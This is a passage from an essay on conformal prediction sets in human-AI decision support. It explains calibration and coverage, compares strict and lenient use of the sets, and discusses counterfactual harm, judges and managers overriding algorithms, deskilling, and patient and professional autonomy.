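4. Accuracy matters more than freedom in this task.

Experiments can show whether a system is reliable and what users do with their freedom, but they can't settle whether a task has a correct answer or how much accuracy would justify a loss of freedom.

### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a short list of possible answers that a system offers instead of a single answer. Suppose a doctor has to decide which skin condition a photograph shows, and a model gives a probability for each condition. The system's builder needs a rule for which conditions to list, and the usual method, conformal prediction, derives it from cases with known answers.

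The builder first sets some of these cases aside as a calibration set. For each case, he takes the probability that the model gave to the correct condition and subtracts it from 1. A score of 0.10 means that the model gave the correct condition 90%, and a score of 0.90 means that it gave it only 10%. Suppose there are nine cases, with these scores in order:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

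He then decides how often the list should contain the correct answer, say 80% of the time. With m calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the score at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The system lists every condition with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%. If a new photograph gets 50% for eczema, 35% for psoriasis and 15% for ringworm, the doctor sees "eczema, psoriasis". If it gets 92% for eczema, she sees only "eczema".

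This works because, if the new patient resembles the nine earlier patients, her score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of those places it is no higher than the cutoff, so the list contains the correct condition 80% of the time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) states the general guarantee that this share lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). With 999 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5%, it lies between 95% and 95.1%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its lists will be longer.

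But the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the lists contain the correct condition for 891 of 900 patients with light skin and 59 of 100 with dark skin. Coverage is 95% overall but 59% for people with dark skin. The guarantee can also fail if the hospital starts treating different patients or buys a new camera, so a hospital that relies on it has to keep checking coverage on its own patients.

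A prediction set also doesn't show which of its members are more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. For a yes-or-no question, it gives little information. The biopsy tool could list "cancer", "no cancer" or both. If it lists one, it has made the prediction for the doctor. If it lists both, she learns only that the model couldn't rule either out. A patient with a 5% threshold needs the probability itself to apply it.

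### Choosing from the set or leaving it

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) compared a strict system, in which people had to choose from the set, with a lenient one, in which they could also give an answer outside it. The task was to identify the object in a distorted photograph from 16 possible labels. They collected 194,407 predictions from 2,751 participants. People were more accurate with the strict system.

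Letting users choose a label outside the set helps when the right label is missing, but hurts when they leave a set that contains it. Suppose 95 of 100 sets contain the right label, and users who must choose from the set get 90 answers right. If they could choose outside it, they might correctly answer one of the five cases with a missing label but get four others wrong that they would otherwise have got right, for a total of 87 right answers.

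De Toni and colleagues report that this is roughly what happened. With the lenient system, people chose the right label when the set omitted it less often than they chose a wrong label when the set included the right one. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm from letting people choose outside the set, because some of the wrong labels they chose may have been in the set, and the strict system would have allowed those choices too. The difference in overall accuracy between the two systems is better evidence.

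To estimate how much prediction sets could help, De Toni and colleagues simulated people from records of the mistakes that real people had made on their own. The table shows the results with an ordinary conformal method:

| Distortion of the photographs | Person alone | Model alone | Person choosing from the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (least) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
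| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| 125 (most) | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% |

The figures in the last column are probably a little too high, because the researchers used whichever miss rate worked best on the test photographs. The 2,751 real participants saw photographs with a distortion of 110. Their accuracy differed from that in a simulation of this kind but followed the same trend.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of decisions. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares and the player puts out one burning square at a time. An AI agent scored the burning squares from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only those with scores within ε of the best. If three squares scored 1, 0.95 and 0.60, an ε of 0.1 would leave the first two, apart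 from a small random adjustment. At ε = 0 the player could only do what the AI would have done, and at ε = 1 could choose any burning square.

At the best setting, around 0.1, restricted players scored 29.65% better than unrestricted players and 2.31% better than the AI alone, with scores depending on how many squares caught fire. But the experiment doesn't show that the restriction caused the improvement over unrestricted players, because those players had no help from the AI. Restricted players could see which squares the AI had ruled out, and they might have done as well if they had been free to ignore that information. Unlike the photograph study, the experiment had no lenient condition to test this.

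Other evidence suggests that the information in a set is valuable in itself. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. Conformal sets are longer when the model is less certain, so users can judge from a set's length how hard the case is. However, accuracy fell for some groups in the data.

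The evidence that users do better when they cannot choose an option outside the set comes mainly from one large study of photographs, whose participants were not specialists with private knowledge of the case. A doctor who has examined the patient might have better reasons to choose an option outside the set.

### When the right answer is missing

A user of a strict system can't succeed if the prediction set lacks the right answer, however much she knows. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say that a system causes counterfactual harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. They assume that removing wrong answers from a set never turns a user's success into a failure. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the user would have been right alone and the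 set lacks the right answer.

Accuracy can rise even when this harm is large. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first is correct, the expert can only guess among the three. When the second or third is correct, she chooses correctly 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first.

| The expert may choose from | Right when answer 1 is correct | Right when answer 2 or 3 is correct | Right overall |
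|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers | 33% | 60% | 49% |
| Answers 2 and 3 | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The set of options that makes her most accurate leaves out the most likely answer. If the options were diseases, every patient with the most common one would get a wrong diagnosis. A third of those patients, or 13% of all patients, would have been diagnosed correctly if the system had not restricted the doctor's choices. A hospital that measured only accuracy would still record an improvement of 11 percentage points.

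An ordinary conformal method would not produce this set, because it adds answers in order of probability. De Toni and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming and propose an algorithm that also considers other sets. In their simulation, the algorithm raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.5% on photographs with a distortion of 110. A builder who cares only about accuracy has reason to use it, even though it may exclude a likely answer that users find hard to recognise.

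Straitouri and colleagues offer a way to limit the harm before anyone uses the system. The builder collects n cases in which people answered without help. For each possible cutoff, he counts the cases, k, in which the person was right but the set would have lacked the right answer. A cutoff is acceptable if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is now the highest rate of harm that he will allow. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, k can be at most nine.

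In tests, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a limit of 1%. The method also relies on an assumption that nobody can verify, because it is about what the same person would have done with two different sets of options. Experiments can test a weaker assumption, but under it the method gives only a range for the harm, which is often wide. The method also counts every mistake equally, so calling a melanoma a harmless mole counts the same as confusing two mild rashes.

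In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent approach in which the expert first proposes a set of answers. The AI then removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones that she missed. The method limits how often the AI may remove a correct answer she proposed and sets how often it must add a correct answer she left out. They prove that the best rule needs only two cutoffs, one for the expert's suggestions and one for all other answers.

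Suppose the cutoffs are 5% for the doctor's suggestions and 20% for other diagnoses. She proposes eczema and psoriasis, and the model gives eczema 50%, ringworm 30%, lupus 18% and psoriasis 2%. The final set is eczema and ringworm. In tests on photographs, numerical predictions and medical diagnoses, such sets were smaller than those from the person or the AI alone, contained the right answer more often, or both. Noorani and colleagues evaluated the sets but not the decisions people would make with them. The AI can still remove a diagnosis that the doctor has good reason to suspect, so she would need a way to put it back.

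### Managers and judges who overrode a tool

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who had more discretion than the participants in these experiments. The managers worked at 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test gave each applicant one of three ratings, and managers could still hire someone with a worse rating over someone with a better one. After the companies began using the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

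If managers had mostly used private knowledge to make exceptions, their hires should have lasted at least as long as other people's. Hoffman and colleagues also used productivity data to check whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, and found no sign of this. Their result supports limiting exceptions in these jobs, though it describes managers' average results and doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

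Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They estimated statistically what detained defendants would have done if released. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. A ban on overrides would improve most judges' results but prevent these judges from using what they know. A court could instead let judges keep their discretion if their past overrides had turned out well. It would need many overrides from each judge to tell skill from luck, and would have to keep collecting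 them, because it can't assess the overrides of a judge who isn't allowed to make any.

Both studies are better evidence about professionals than the photograph experiment, and both suggest that giving users more freedom often makes their decisions less accurate. They also show that the effect varies between users, so a profession can do worse with more freedom overall even if some of its members do not.

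### When accuracy is the wrong standard

The photographs had labels that people agreed on. De Toni and colleagues note that the recorded labels came from a majority vote, but few would argue that whether a picture shows a dog or a bear depends on the viewer's values. A patient's decision about a biopsy does depend on his values, and a system that ruled out "wait" would only stop him from disagreeing with an expert panel.

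The patient's choice also changes what happens next, whereas labelling a photograph doesn't change what it shows. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends prediction sets to decisions like this, where each action, such as having the biopsy now, repeating the scan or waiting, has its own possible outcomes. But the framework also needs a utility function, which assigns a value to every combination of action and outcome. If the builder supplies those values and the system then removes the options that score badly, the builder has made the patient's trade-off for him, much as with a fixed threshold. The patient could instead supply the values himself, or see the possible outcomes of every option and choose without assigning values.

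The bail results have a similar weakness. Such studies score an override by whether the defendant later missed court or was rearrested, and rearrest is only a proxy for crime. If a judge releases a man with a high predicted risk because he cares for a disabled son, and he then misses a hearing, the evaluators will record an error. But the judge may have assessed his risk correctly and decided that the son's welfare mattered more. Some of the 90% may have had such reasons. These reasons seem unlikely to explain overrides that were no better than random, but we can't tell from accuracy figures alone how often they do.

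In the wildfire game, the researchers set the players' level of freedom, ε, to the value that gave the highest score. Players had some freedom because they improved on the AI's choices. If they could no longer improve on the choices of a better AI, the best setting would be zero. That would be harmless in a game whose only purpose is to save trees. But a judge or a patient still has a claim to decide when a machine becomes more accurate, so whoever sets their level of freedom has to consider more than accuracy.

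### Skills that users stop practising

A restriction that improves decisions now may leave users less able to decide later. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using it to 22.4% afterwards.

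These were experienced doctors, so the result can't be explained by trainees never having learned the skill. But the study was observational, and other changes may have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI who commented on the study, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tiredness could have contributed. The patients may also have differed. In addition, the AI only marked places on the screen and didn't restrict what the doctors could do. The study is therefore a reason to watch for loss of skill under a strict system, but it doesn't show how large that loss would be.

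Loss of skill would also make counterfactual harm look smaller than it is. Suppose the system's sets leave out the right answer in five of 100 cases, and a doctor would have got four of those right on her own, so the harm is 4%. If she loses practice and would get only one right, the measured harm falls to 1%, although the system hasn't improved. A hospital could avoid this mistake by comparing the system with doctors' performance before it was introduced, and by having doctors decide some cases without it. Regular unaided practice would make some decisions about patients less accurate, unless the doctors practised on old cases.

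Some skills may not be worth preserving if doing so makes decisions less accurate. Buijsman and colleagues allow that this may be so for programmers who now code better with assistance. The question is harder when a doctor needs the skill to notice that the system has failed, or to choose well among the answers it leaves her.

### Whose freedom is at stake?

Requiring a doctor to choose from a list of skin conditions may give her patient a better diagnosis. Funer and Wiesing argue that professional freedom matters only because it serves patients. If they are right, the doctor has no strong objection to a restriction that serves them better. De Toni and colleagues mention a precedent in aviation, where automated systems prevent pilots from taking certain actions, and passengers have good reason to want this even if pilots don't.

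The argument doesn't apply to the patient's own choices, because he bears most of the consequences. Even a well-meant restriction on the doctor can take away one of the patient's options, such as a repeat scan that no longer appears on her screen. A hospital can avoid this by restricting the list of diagnoses but not the list of treatments.

In court, restricting when a judge can override an algorithm may help or harm the defendant, depending on which overrides are forbidden. A rule against detaining people whom the algorithm would release protects some defendants from a judge's mistakes. But a rule against releasing people whom the algorithm would detain prevents the judge from showing mercy, even if a defendant persuades her that he deserves a chance.

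### Choosing to be restricted

A defender of restriction can reply that relying on a better source is itself an exercise of autonomy. People can have good reasons to limit their own choices, and the strict and lenient comparison provides one. A doctor who knows she is bad at judging when to choose a diagnosis outside the list can better achieve her own aim of diagnosing correctly by agreeing in advance to stay within it.

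This reply works when she has actually made that choice. Suppose a dermatologist reviews 40 cases in which she rejected the list and finds that she was right in six, while the list contained the right answer in 30. She decides to use the strict version for routine photographs over the next six months. She knows that the system removes options and can see which ones. Her evidence comes from patients like those she will treat, and she agrees with how the system measures success. She could have refused without being penalised, and she can stop after the six months. She can't reject the list in individual cases during that time, but she used her own judgement in accepting the restriction.

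If the hospital imposes the same system on the doctor, she may have equally good reasons to accept it, but that doesn't mean she has accepted it. The hospital must instead justify the restriction by its benefit to her patients. That may well be enough for identifying rashes, provided the hospital has checked the harm as well as the average accuracy and gives her a way to report a missing diagnosis.

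Restricting a patient's choices usually benefits others too little to justify doing it without his agreement. He can reasonably let a doctor whose choices are restricted identify his condition, since he wants the correct answer and has no special claim to choose it. He can also knowingly delegate the biopsy decision to the hospital's rule. If he would rather set his own threshold for a biopsy, evidence that restricted users are more accurate gives him no reason to change his mind, because he disagrees with the hospital about the threshold, not the facts.
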